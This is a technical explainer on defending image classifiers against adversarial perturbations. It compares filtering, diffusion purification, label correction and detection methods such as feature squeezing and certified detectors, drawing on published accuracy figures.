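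Software could reject the altered picture only by examining how its pixel values relate to one another, as a detector does, or by comparing them with the original, which the service has never had. The remaining option is to change the pixels before classification.

### Rounding pixel values

A useful transformation has to restore the correct label on altered pictures without disturbing the labels of clean ones. Reducing bit depth is the simplest candidate. To reduce a value x on the 0-to-1 scale to i bits, software computes

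x̂ = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Rounding pixel values to 1 bit makes each one 0 or 1, while rounding to 5 bits allows 32 possible values, spaced 1/31 apart. The rounding formula assumes a 0-to-1 scale, so rounding has to come before normalisation.

Xu and colleagues tested this and two kinds of smoothing on the three networks from their comparison of attacks. The table's FGSM column covers the same 100 pictures per network, and the attack was static.

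| Pictures | Filter | Accuracy on FGSM pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 54% | 99.43% |
| | 1-bit rounding | 92% | 99.33% |
| | 2×2 median | 61% | 99.28% |
| | 3×3 median | 59% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 15% | 94.84% |
| | 5-bit rounding | 17% | 94.55% |
| | 4-bit rounding | 21% | 93.11% |
| | 2×2 median | 38% | 89.29% |
| | Non-local means | 27% | 91.18% |
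| ImageNet | None | 1% | 69.70% |
| | 5-bit rounding | 2% | 69.40% |
| | 4-bit rounding | 5% | 68.00% |
| | 2×2 median | 22% | 65.40% |
| | 3×3 median | 33% | 62.10% |
| | Non-local means | 10% | 65.40% |

One-bit rounding restored the correct classification of most attacked digits and barely lowered accuracy on clean ones. On colour pictures, 5-bit rounding had little effect. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 15% to 17%, a difference of two pictures out of 100, which is well within the margin of error.

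The difference arises because most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to 0 or 1. The attack moved them by about 0.30, which takes a black pixel from 0 to 0.30 and a white one from 1 to 0.70. Both stay on their original side of 0.5, so rounding returns them to 0 and 1. The perturbation survives only at pixels that began between about 0.20 and 0.80, mostly along the edges of strokes.

Rounding CIFAR-10 pixel values to 5 bits preserves the FGSM perturbation on average. The attack moved each value by 0.016, about half the 0.032 step between 5-bit values. Because the values in a colour photograph are spread fairly evenly over any narrow range, about half of them move a whole step after rounding and the rest don't move. For example, a value of 0.400 rounds to 0.387, but the attack raises it to 0.416, which rounds to 0.419, so the shift doubles. A value of 0.450 rounds to 0.452 both before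 and after the attack, so the shift disappears.

Coarser rounding doesn't change the average shift. At 4 bits the steps are 0.067 and about 24% of the pixels move by one step, so the average shift is again 0.016. Rounding adds randomness, but in a linear score over 3,072 inputs the random part mostly cancels while the average shift adds up.

Randomness can undo an attack that has only just succeeded. Four-bit rounding restored 84% of the CIFAR-10 pictures altered by the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. FGSM changes each picture by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller change would work, so many of its pictures end up well past the boundary between two labels.

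Xu and colleagues use the filters for detection, by comparing the network's predictions before and after filtering. They don't recommend any single filter as a defence, since an attacker who knows about 1-bit rounding can set pixels just above or below 0.5.

### Smoothing

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value in a small window around it. The 2×2 version in the table has four values in its window, so it takes the larger of the middle two. At the borders, it mirrors the image to fill the window.

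Median filters are best at removing isolated black and white specks. In one test on CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter restored 88% of the images when the attacker made large changes to a few pixels. FGSM slightly alters nearly every pixel, and those changes are harder to remove.

If FGSM moves each pixel in a patch of uniform colour up or down by ε, with no relation between neighbouring signs, a 3×3 median filter still leaves each pixel ε above or below the original colour. But it replaces the sign of each change with the majority sign in the window. The new sign matches the old one 64% of the time, so the perturbation's effect on a linear score falls to about 27% of its original size. A 2×2 filter leaves about 38% of the effect, and rounding leaves all of it. Real pictures have texture and neighbouring changes often have related signs, so these figures are only a guide, but they fit the ImageNet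 results, where 3×3 smoothing worked better than 2×2 and both worked better than rounding.

For each small patch, non-local means searches a larger area for similar patches and averages them. If the noise in those patches is random, averaging cancels most of it while preserving edges. The version in the table compares 3×3 patches within an 11×11 area. It restored fewer FGSM pictures than the 2×2 median on both colour sets.

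On the colour datasets, all three smoothing filters restored more pictures attacked with the basic iterative method than with FGSM. The 2×2 median filter, for instance, restored 56% of the iterative pictures on CIFAR-10 and 38% of the FGSM ones. The iterative method had changed each pixel by only half as much. FGSM can therefore be harder to clean up, even though it succeeds less often against an undefended network.

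Smoothing also removes detail that the classifier uses. The 2×2 median filter reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures by 5.6 percentage points, and the 3×3 median filter reduced it by 7.6 points on ImageNet. If a service applied the CIFAR-10 filter to 1,000 pictures, one of which was an attack, it would mislabel about 55 more of the clean pictures, while the chance of labelling the attacked one correctly would rise from 15% to 38%. The filter is therefore worth using only if attacks are common or a successful one would be very harmful.

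### JPEG compression and autoencoders

JPEG compression also works by rounding, but it first describes each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a mix of 64 patterns, from smooth to rapidly varying. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the steps range from 10 for some smooth patterns to 121 for some rapidly varying ones.

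JPEG removes only part of an FGSM perturbation. A perturbation of 4 grey levels with random signs typically changes each of the 64 numbers by about 4. Rapidly varying patterns are weak in most photographs, so their numbers are near zero, much as the pixels of a handwritten digit are near 0 or 1. Rounding these numbers to a multiple of 121 resets them to zero, which removes the change. The numbers for smooth patterns are larger and more spread out, and they are rounded in steps of 10 to 16, so the perturbation survives on average, as it did under 5-bit rounding.

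Lower JPEG quality settings use larger quantisation steps, but even heavy compression fails to undo most attacks. Xu and colleagues cite a test by Kurakin and colleagues in which JPEG at a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a perturbation of 16 grey levels. The test did not measure how much this compression reduces accuracy on clean images.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. An operator can train one on clean pictures and use it as a filter, because compression tends to remove fine patterns that clean pictures don't share. The output is the same size as the original, so the classifier needs no changes. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) reproduces results from Kao and colleagues (2022) on how often each filter restored the correct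 label to FGSM pictures.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 38.9% | 27.9% |
| Turning random pixels black | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| JPEG compression | 3.7% | 9.3% |

The autoencoder did best but still failed on at least half the images. Unlike the other filters, it also needs training for each kind of input.

Results for one classifier may not carry over to another. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, tested SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression, on three face recognition networks under a 10-step PGD attack. Without SHIELD, none of the networks got more than 0.3% of the images right. With it, accuracy under attack was 84.1% for one network but 27.6% and 17.3% for the other two.

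### Rebuilding the picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from pictures. Many image generators start from pure noise and remove it in stages. Purification uses a diffusion model to clean an uploaded image before classification. The best-known version, DiffPure, dates from 2022.

The first step adds noise on purpose:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

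Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. In the second step, the diffusion model removes the noise in stages, and the classifier receives the result.

If a is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, a budget of 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.031, which the formula shrinks to 0.028. The noise has a typical size of 0.45, about 16 times larger. But in a linear score over 150,528 inputs, aligned changes move the score about 388 times as far as random ones of the same size, so the perturbation would still move it about 24 times as far as the noise. Much of the cleaning therefore has to happen in the second step, where the model fills in fine detail from what it has learned about photographs rather than from the upload.

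The main difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. Too little lets the model preserve the perturbation along with the picture, while too much may lead it to rebuild a convincing photograph of something else. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theory behind DiffPure shows that clean and altered pictures become statistically alike as noise increases, but does not guarantee that the rebuilt picture belongs to the same category.

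NADD adds more noise than earlier methods and compensates by pulling the image back towards the upload as it removes the noise. It pulls towards a random point near the upload, because pulling towards the upload itself would restore the perturbation. The pull also has to stop early, because robust accuracy fell almost to zero when Nguyen and colleagues continued it until the end of denoising.

The table gives their comparison on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The times are for one image on an H100, a data-centre chip.

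| Defence | Seconds per picture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.13 | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| A 2023 variant with eight rounds of purification | 46.98 | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| NADD | 1.08 | 76.23% | 44.23% |
| Best adversarially trained network listed | no purification | 63.86% | 39.11% |

NADD's gain in speed is much clearer than its gain in robustness. Its robust accuracy is 2 percentage points higher than the eight-round variant's, but Nguyen and colleagues measured it on 512 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. They took the accuracies of the other methods from earlier papers. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per picture, so one chip can purify 80,000 pictures a day, compared with about 1,800 for the eight-round variant.

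Some purifiers are faster still. In *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to clean a picture in one step, guided by a map of its edges. They report that it takes 0.1 seconds per picture and reaches a robust accuracy of 74.19% on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues' purifier, DBLP, takes about 0.2 seconds. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 80.55% to 78.2% and raised its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 0.01% to 75.6%.

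These times depend on the equipment and settings. For DiffPure, Huang and colleagues give about 53 seconds, while Nguyen and colleagues timed it at 4.13 seconds. For the one-step method, Huang and colleagues give 0.8 seconds, while Lei and colleagues timed it at 0.1 seconds. An operator therefore has to measure the delay on the service's own hardware.

The robust accuracies are even harder to compare. Huang and colleagues trained DBLP on perturbations that 100-step PGD had computed against ResNet-50, the same attack and network as in the main test. Under a different attack with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 63.0% for ResNet-50 and 38.2% for a vision transformer. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn in *TARO* that results for purifiers can be substantially overstated when the attack does not fully account for the purifier. Their method cleans the image at several noise levels and combines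 the results, using high noise for the overall structure and low noise for the details.

Other results from 2026 show the same spread. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) is mainly about removing the perturbations that people add to their pictures to stop AI tools from editing them, but it also reports classification results. On 1,024 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, a purifier called EditorClean kept 69.0% clean accuracy and 65.6% robust accuracy, while the undefended classifier got none right under attack. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the highest clean accuracy on ImageNet was 80.20% and the highest robust accuracy was 36.87%, from different purifiers.

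These tests use attacks that take many steps, so they don't measure how well a purifier removes an FGSM perturbation of the same budget. In Xu and colleagues' tests, such a perturbation survived smoothing better than an iterative one. An operator considering a purifier should test it with FGSM as well.

### Correcting the label by attacking again

Morimoto and colleagues propose attacking the altered picture a second time to recover its original label. An adversarial example often lies close to the boundary it has just crossed, so a small push away from the wrong label may send it back. If x′ is the altered picture and y′ the wrong label, the method computes

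x″ = x′ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y′))

The defence computes the gradient once, then raises η in steps of 0.001 until the label changes. It takes the new label as its estimate of the original label.

In the four-pixel example, FGSM lowered the picture's score from 0.8 to −0.4 and changed its label from class 1 to class 0. The second attack raises the score by 8 for each unit of η, so the label returns to class 1 once η exceeds 0.05.

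Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each attack on each dataset. When the first attack was untargeted FGSM, the second attack recovered the correct label for 99.9% of images from MNIST, 99.2% from CIFAR-10 and 92.6% from ImageNet. The results were very different for targeted attacks. The table shows the share of labels recovered when FGSM aimed for the label that the network ranked second, third, fourth or fifth on the original image.

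| Target label | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 99.0% | 95.7% | 91.7% |
| Third | 29.9% | 27.0% | 39.0% |
| Fourth | 15.8% | 15.2% | 25.1% |
| Fifth | 17.2% | 12.2% | 15.6% |

An untargeted attack usually pushes a picture into the most likely wrong category, which tends to share a boundary with the right one. A picture pushed towards the fifth-ranked label may have other categories between it and the right one, and the second attack stops at the first of these it reaches. Forcing the fifth-ranked label in one step also takes a much larger change. On ImageNet, the average L2 change was 23.6, compared with 2.4 for the second-ranked label, or roughly 15 and 1.5 grey levels per value. Iterative attacks reached the fifth-ranked label with far smaller changes, and the defence still recovered 85% to 90% of the pictures made with the basic iterative method.

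The high rates for untargeted FGSM may also overstate how well the defence works. The average L2 change on ImageNet was 1.18, less than one grey level per value, so these images had probably only just crossed the decision boundary. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 12, and images attacked with that whole budget would probably be harder to correct.

A cruder method came close on ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues made 25 copies of each altered picture, added random noise to each and took a majority vote among the labels. At the best noise level they tried, this recovered 90.9% of the FGSM pictures. On CIFAR-10 the same level recovered only 13.9%, and the best level, a tenth as strong, recovered 57.0%. The noise level therefore has to be tuned to the dataset, while the second attack needs hardly any such tuning.

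The second attack always changes the label, including correct labels on clean pictures, so it is only usable behind a detector. Morimoto and colleagues paired it with a detector that flags pictures whose labels change unusually easily. On ImageNet the detector flagged every FGSM picture, and the combination labelled 95.4% of them correctly. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 81.2%, and the combination labelled 63.2% correctly. The detector also flagged 12.4% of clean ImageNet pictures and 13.4% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and the second attack then gave them wrong labels.

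## Detecting suspicious images

A detector flags an image if something about it suggests an attack, so that the service can refuse it or pass it to a person. It doesn't have to recover the correct label, and it leaves the pixels unchanged, whereas cleaning alters every image, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate images that it flags. The two rates have to be read together, because a detector that flags every image has a rate of 100% on both.

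Unless stated otherwise, the detection rates in this section are for static attacks, which don't take the detector into account. An attacker who knows about the detector can usually evade it more often.

### What detectors measure

Detectors draw on four kinds of evidence.

- **Disagreement between predictions.** The operator classifies the picture several times, changing it slightly each time or switching off random parts of the network. A photograph of a panda normally remains a panda after light smoothing, but an adversarial label may not survive it.
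- **Image statistics.** Software measures properties of the pixels, such as how much of the picture consists of fine detail. FGSM moves neighbouring pixels up and down almost independently, which adds fine detail that smooth areas of a photograph lack.
- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers that the classifier's hidden layers produce. The detector compares them with the numbers that legitimate pictures produce.
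- **A second network trained on known attacks.** The operator generates adversarial examples, mixes them with clean pictures and trains a network to separate the two.

The table shows what each kind of detector needs once it is running.

| Evidence | Needs the image only? | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictions | No | Probabilities from several runs, and sometimes control over its random parts |
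| Image statistics | Yes | None |
| Internal activations | No | Values from its hidden layers |
| Second network | Sometimes | None if it examines pixels, hidden-layer values if it examines activations |

An operator who rents a classifier from another company can usually see its output probabilities but not its activations, which rules out detectors that need activations. A detector that examines only the image can run before the classifier and keeps working if the operator replaces the classifier. However, it cannot determine whether a strange-looking image would fool the classifier.

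The categories overlap, because a detector based on image statistics may also learn from known attacks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, describe another way to sort detectors, by whether they are trained on adversarial examples. A detector trained only on clean pictures can't overfit to one attack, but it may flag legitimate pictures of a kind it has rarely seen.

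### Feature squeezing step by step

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed, looks for disagreement between predictions. It applies rounding and smoothing filters to copies of the upload, classifies the original and each copy, and compares the probabilities. If p is the list of probabilities for the original and p′ the list for a filtered copy, the score is the L1 difference between them:

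score = |p₁ − p′₁| + |p₂ − p′₂| + … + |pₖ − p′ₖ|

The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if the network is certain of one label for the original and of another for the copy. The joint detector flags the picture if the largest score from any of its filters exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that a network with three labels classifies it as a gibbon. These made-up probabilities show the calculation.

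| Version of the picture | Panda | Gibbon | Bear | L1 difference from the upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As uploaded | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | |
| Rounded to 5 bits | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2×2 median filter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| Non-local means | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The joint score of 1.34 is above the threshold of 1.2128 that Xu and colleagues used for ImageNet, so the detector flags the picture. Rounding alone or non-local means alone would have missed it.

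The score is twice the amount of probability that moves from some labels to others. In the median row, "gibbon" loses 0.67, which the other two labels gain. A threshold of 1.2128 therefore requires about 61% of the probability to move. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.1402, or 57%, but for MNIST it was only 0.0029, or about 0.15%. Filtering barely affects the network's answers on clean digits, so even a tiny shift is suspicious. On colour photographs, the same filters sometimes change the answer for a clean picture, so the threshold has to be higher. Xu and colleagues set each threshold using clean pictures alone, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%.

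Taking the largest score makes sense because different filters undo different attacks and the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. But one filter that spoils a legitimate picture is enough to trigger a false alarm. The detector also adds computation, since with three filters the network has to classify every upload four times.

### Good average results, poor results for FGSM

Xu and colleagues tested many combinations of filters. The table gives the detection rates of the best combination for each dataset. The Carlini–Wagner row is for the L∞ version of the attack, with the next label in the list as its target.

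| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| All attacks together | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

The detector caught about 85% of adversarial pictures across all attacks on the colour datasets, but only about a fifth of FGSM pictures on CIFAR-10 and fewer than half on ImageNet. The overall rates are high partly because of the mix of attacks. Six of the nine attacks on ImageNet were versions of Carlini–Wagner, and the detector caught at least 91% of the successful examples from each.

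The FGSM rates come from small samples. They correspond to 10 of 48 images on CIFAR-10 and 23 of 53 on ImageNet, with margins of error of about 11 and 13 percentage points. These margins are far too small to explain the gap between the FGSM and Carlini–Wagner rates.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector does badly on FGSM and the basic iterative method because these attacks make larger changes, and the filters are best at removing small ones. Their CIFAR-10 measurements support this for FGSM, whose average L2 change was 0.86, compared with 0.45 for the Carlini–Wagner attack in the table. But the basic iterative method made smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner by both L2 (0.37) and L∞ (0.008 against 0.012), and the detector still missed almost half of its images, so size alone can't explain the poor results.

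The distance each attack pushes a picture past the decision boundary is probably more important. Carlini–Wagner pictures have only just crossed it, so filters easily restore the correct label, as rounding does. FGSM and the basic iterative method often push pictures well past it. If no filter changes the wrong label, the predictions agree and the score stays low. With the 2×2 median filter, the network correctly classified about 84% of the Carlini–Wagner pictures on CIFAR-10, more than twice the share for FGSM.

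The detector can also miss a picture even when smoothing restores its correct label. On ImageNet, the network's average confidence under FGSM was only 64%. If the wrong label has a probability of 0.55 and smoothing moves all of it to the correct label, the score is 1.10, which is below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch this picture but also flag more legitimate ones.

The detector flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, which are altered pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly. This rate is well above the false positive rate, so the detector may give an operator some warning of an attacker who is still experimenting.

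Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector that uses an autoencoder as its filter. They adjusted feature squeezing to match MagNet's false positive rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing then caught 78.8% of successful attacks on MNIST, against 95.6% for MagNet, and 61.9% on CIFAR-10, against 50.5% for MagNet. The stricter limit on false positives had lowered feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

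### When a stronger attack replaces a simple one

Many early detectors did very well in tests that used FGSM and other simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt ten of them in 2017 and tried a targeted version of their own L2 attack. They first ran it as a static attack, aimed only at the classifier. Six of the ten were much less effective than their inventors had believed.

The table shows four of the ten detectors. For the one that applies linear tests, the simple attack is the L-BFGS method from 2013. For the others, the simple attacks are FGSM and JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

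| Detector | Simple attacks | Carlini–Wagner on MNIST | Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false positives |
| Second network examining hidden layers | 99% | | 81%, with 28% false positives |
| Linear tests on hidden layers (first stage) | 80%, with no false positives | 62%, with 37% false positives | 56%, with 40% false positives |
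| Disagreement when random units are off | 96%, with under 1% false positives | 75% | 95% |

The second network that examined hidden layers did much worse against the stronger attack than its almost perfect earlier results. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train missed 19% of the adversarial examples and flagged more than a quarter of the legitimate pictures. They found it hard to train, and the results varied a lot with the settings.

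Training on the new attack doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner trained the linear tests on Carlini–Wagner examples and still got the poor results in the table. The detector applies these tests in a chain and rejects a picture if any test rejects it, so false alarms accumulate. The whole chain rejected 92% of legitimate pictures on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

The detector that switches off random units held up best. It runs the image through the network about 30 times, with different units off each time, and measures how much the probabilities vary. Like feature squeezing, it relies on wrong answers changing easily. It caught 95% of the stronger attack's examples on CIFAR-10, but only 75% on MNIST.

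#### Two misleading signals

Some of the early success came from quirks of the test images. One detector used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from most variation to least. Adversarial digits had unusually large components along the lowest-ranked directions, and this seemed to be a basic property of adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner traced the signal to the border of the picture. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so the outermost pixels are almost always zero. The lowest-ranked 74 of the 784 directions consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training pictures. An attack that brightens a few border pixels even slightly is therefore easy to detect. Checking whether the border is black would probably work about as well. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, they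 found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial pictures.

Another detector estimated density by measuring how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the label the classifier had chosen. It assumed that an adversarial image labelled "cat" would lie far from real cats. This worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from, so any threshold that flagged one of these examples as untypical would also have flagged its original.

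Adversarial images may go undetected even when a large batch is tested together. One statistical test, which checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, failed to distinguish natural images from Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 using all 10,000 test images.

#### Why one attack is not enough for a test

Feature squeezing did well against Carlini–Wagner but badly against FGSM on colour pictures, while the second network that examined hidden layers did well against FGSM but badly against Carlini–Wagner. The experiments used different classifiers and settings, but the size of the perturbation could explain the contrast. Detectors that look for the perturbation itself work better when it is large, as FGSM's usually is, while those that try to undo it work better when it is small and the picture has only just crossed the classifier's decision boundary.

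FGSM is therefore not easy for every detector to catch, even though it is a weak attack on the classifier. An operator choosing a detector needs separate detection rates for FGSM and for a minimum-change attack such as Carlini–Wagner, measured at the same false positive rate. Running one detector of each type might cover both weaknesses, but their false alarms would add up.

### Newer detectors

#### Fifty-one measurements of the image

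Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, return to image statistics. Their detector reduces each picture to 51 numbers and gives these to a small conventional classifier with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters. ResNet-50 has more than 25 million. The numbers are:

- nine that describe how the picture's content divides between broad shapes and fine detail
- 39 that describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness
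- one for the density of edges and one for texture
- one for how far the picture is from a reference set of normal pictures.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, an existing dataset of adversarial ImageNet images. They tried three small classifiers, namely a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows the accuracy of the simplest and the most accurate of these for FGSM. The last column shows the results when the detector was trained on FGSM images and tested on the other attacks.

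| Small classifier | Trained and tested on FGSM | Trained on FGSM, average on other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| XGBoost | 99.75% | 92.4% |

XGBoost was better at detecting the attack it was trained on, but the SVM's accuracy barely fell when the attack changed. Averaged over all four training attacks, accuracy on unfamiliar attacks was 96.9% for the SVM and 95.2% for XGBoost. The detector that performs best on a known attack may therefore be the wrong choice for a service whose operators can't predict which attack it will face.

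These figures are accuracies on sets that are half clean and half adversarial, not detection rates. An accuracy of 92.4% could mean a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 15%, depending on how many of the misclassified pictures were clean. XGBoost's AUC, the chance that it scores a random adversarial picture higher than a random clean one, averaged 99.4% for unfamiliar attacks. The scores still ranked the pictures well, so a different cut-off might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

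Detection accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation. On images altered to bypass the safety rules of vision-language models, accuracy rose from 86.8% with a budget of 16/255 to 94.8% with a budget of 64/255. Most attacks on photographs use budgets of 16/255 or less.

FeatureLens did far better than Carlini and Wagner's earlier work would suggest, since they had found pixel-based detectors too simple to work, sometimes even against FGSM on CIFAR-10. The new results are good evidence that static attacks leave measurable traces in pixels, but weaker evidence of how the detector would perform in a particular service, where film grain, sharpening and repeated JPEG compression also change the amount of fine detail. An operator would need to measure false positives on the service's own uploads.

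#### A second opinion from a hardened copy

Signature-guided training adds a second network and checks whether it disagrees with the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy the classifier and train the copy, which they call the verifier, to label adversarial examples correctly. The original classifier is unchanged and still supplies the service's answers.

The classifier labels each upload, and the verifier assigns a probability to that label. The suspicion score is 1 minus that probability. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" and the verifier assigns "gibbon" a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.92. Each label has its own threshold because the verifier assigns higher probabilities in some categories than in others.

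Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the "signatures" only in training. For each label, they select up to 256 activations that best separate genuine pictures with that label from adversarial examples aimed at it. They then use seven steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to generate training pictures that make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, cause the verifier to make a mistake, and produce activations similar to those of a genuine picture with the wrong label. The verifier learns from these pictures and from clean ones.

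The table gives its results on clean pictures from three datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 93.4% | 96.1% | 73.4% |
| Verifier's accuracy | 85.7% | 93.2% | 68.3% |
| False positive rate | 5.55% | 5.13% | 5.32% |
| Time per picture | 0.36 ms | 0.38 ms | 1.41 ms |

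The verifier is less accurate than the classifier on clean pictures, which would be a serious problem if it replaced the classifier. Here its mistakes can cause false alarms but can't change a label. The detector needs one run through each network, about half the computation of feature squeezing with three filters. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report detection rates only for attacks aimed at both networks, so there is no detection rate for static FGSM to compare with the earlier ones.

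#### Keeping a detector when the classifier changes

A detector that examines activations depends on one particular network, so an operator who upgrades the classifier has to train a new detector. The new classifier's hidden layers may have different sizes, and even layers of the same size will represent pictures differently.

The detector in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) takes activations from four stages of the classifier, from early to late, and reduces each set to 128 numbers. It then measures how similar the four sets are to one another and combines the sets and their similarities into one suspicion score. An attack may disturb the usual relationship between early and late stages even when each stage looks normal by itself.

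When a new classifier arrives, the operator leaves the part that compares the stages unchanged and trains only a small adapter, which converts the new network's activations into a form the old detector can use. The adapter also receives the old network's activations for the same picture and uses them to make a limited correction. Both networks must therefore process every upload for as long as the operator keeps the detector, which adds to the running cost.

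Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. They tried three changes of classifier, from a smaller ResNet to a larger one, from the larger to the smaller, and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. They trained it on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 and varied the labelled data for the adapter from 1% to 100% of the training set. With 1%, training a new detector from scratch worked better on average. As with the verifier, all the detection results are for attacks aimed at both the detector and the classifier.

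### What a certified detector guarantees

Every detection rate so far was measured on particular attacks, whereas a certified detector has a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a stated size. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certified detector as one that flags every altered picture that is within a distance ε of a clean picture and that the classifier labels differently from the clean one. Here ε is an L2 distance, so it is not directly comparable with the ε of FGSM.

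The guarantee does not limit false positives, so a detector that rejected every picture would satisfy it. It also does not cover larger changes or recovery of the right label. An earlier method called CTT guarantees instead that it will not flag clean pictures, but it may miss attacks.

#### The argument from the margin

The margin is the classifier's highest output minus its second highest. If an image changes by a distance d, the list of outputs changes by at most L × d, where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. The difference between any two outputs therefore changes by at most √2 × L × d.

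Suppose the classifier labels the original picture "panda" with a margin of q, and the altered one "gibbon" with a margin of q′. In the original, "panda" leads "gibbon" by at least q. In the altered picture, "gibbon" leads "panda" by at least q′. The difference between the two outputs has therefore changed by at least q + q′, which gives

q + q′ ≤ √2 · L · ε

An attacker with a small budget can therefore cause only small-margin errors. The detector has no access to q, but q can't be negative, so flagging every picture whose margin is at most √2 · L · ε catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. This rule also flags clean pictures with small margins.

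#### Ordinary networks get a weaker guarantee

The argument depends on a reliable value of L for the whole network. Some networks are designed to keep L at 1, though this usually lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues achieved certified detection of 100% on CIFAR-10 with one of these, SortNet. For ordinary networks, the provable values of L are so large that a detector based on them would flag practically every image.

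Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each upload. The first version of their detector attacks the upload again and measures how quickly the margin falls. The second also follows the gradient uphill to a nearby point where the margin is largest and uses the distance to that point as evidence, since adversarial examples tend to lie further from such points. Both versions need the classifier's gradients but no retraining.

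If the estimate of L is too low, the guarantee fails for that picture. On VGG16, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the detectors flagged every adversarial example within the budget, but the guarantee held for only 62% to 82% of them. Checking whether it holds requires both the original and the altered picture, which a tester has. An operator has only the uploaded picture and so can't tell which alarms the guarantee covers.

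False positives are the main drawback. At a radius of 0.5, the second version flagged 93.6% of clean pictures on VGG16, so its perfect detection rate was of little use. Adversarial training, which gives the classifier larger margins, reduced this to 32.2% and kept detection at 99% or more. At a radius of 0.1 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Zhang and colleagues report 100% detection with 3.6% false positives. A²D, an uncertified detector that measures how easily a further attack changes the label, detected 89.5% with 11.2% false positives.

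#### How the radius compares with FGSM

FGSM changes nearly every value in a picture, so the L2 size of its perturbation grows with the square root of the number of values. The table compares the two radii with FGSM perturbations, assuming the transformer takes 224 by 224 pixel colour pictures, as ViT-B/16 usually does.

| | CIFAR-10 | 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Largest equal change to every value | 2.3 grey levels | 0.07 grey levels |
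| L2 size of FGSM at one grey level | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Average L2 size of FGSM in Xu and colleagues' tests | 0.86 | 3.0 |

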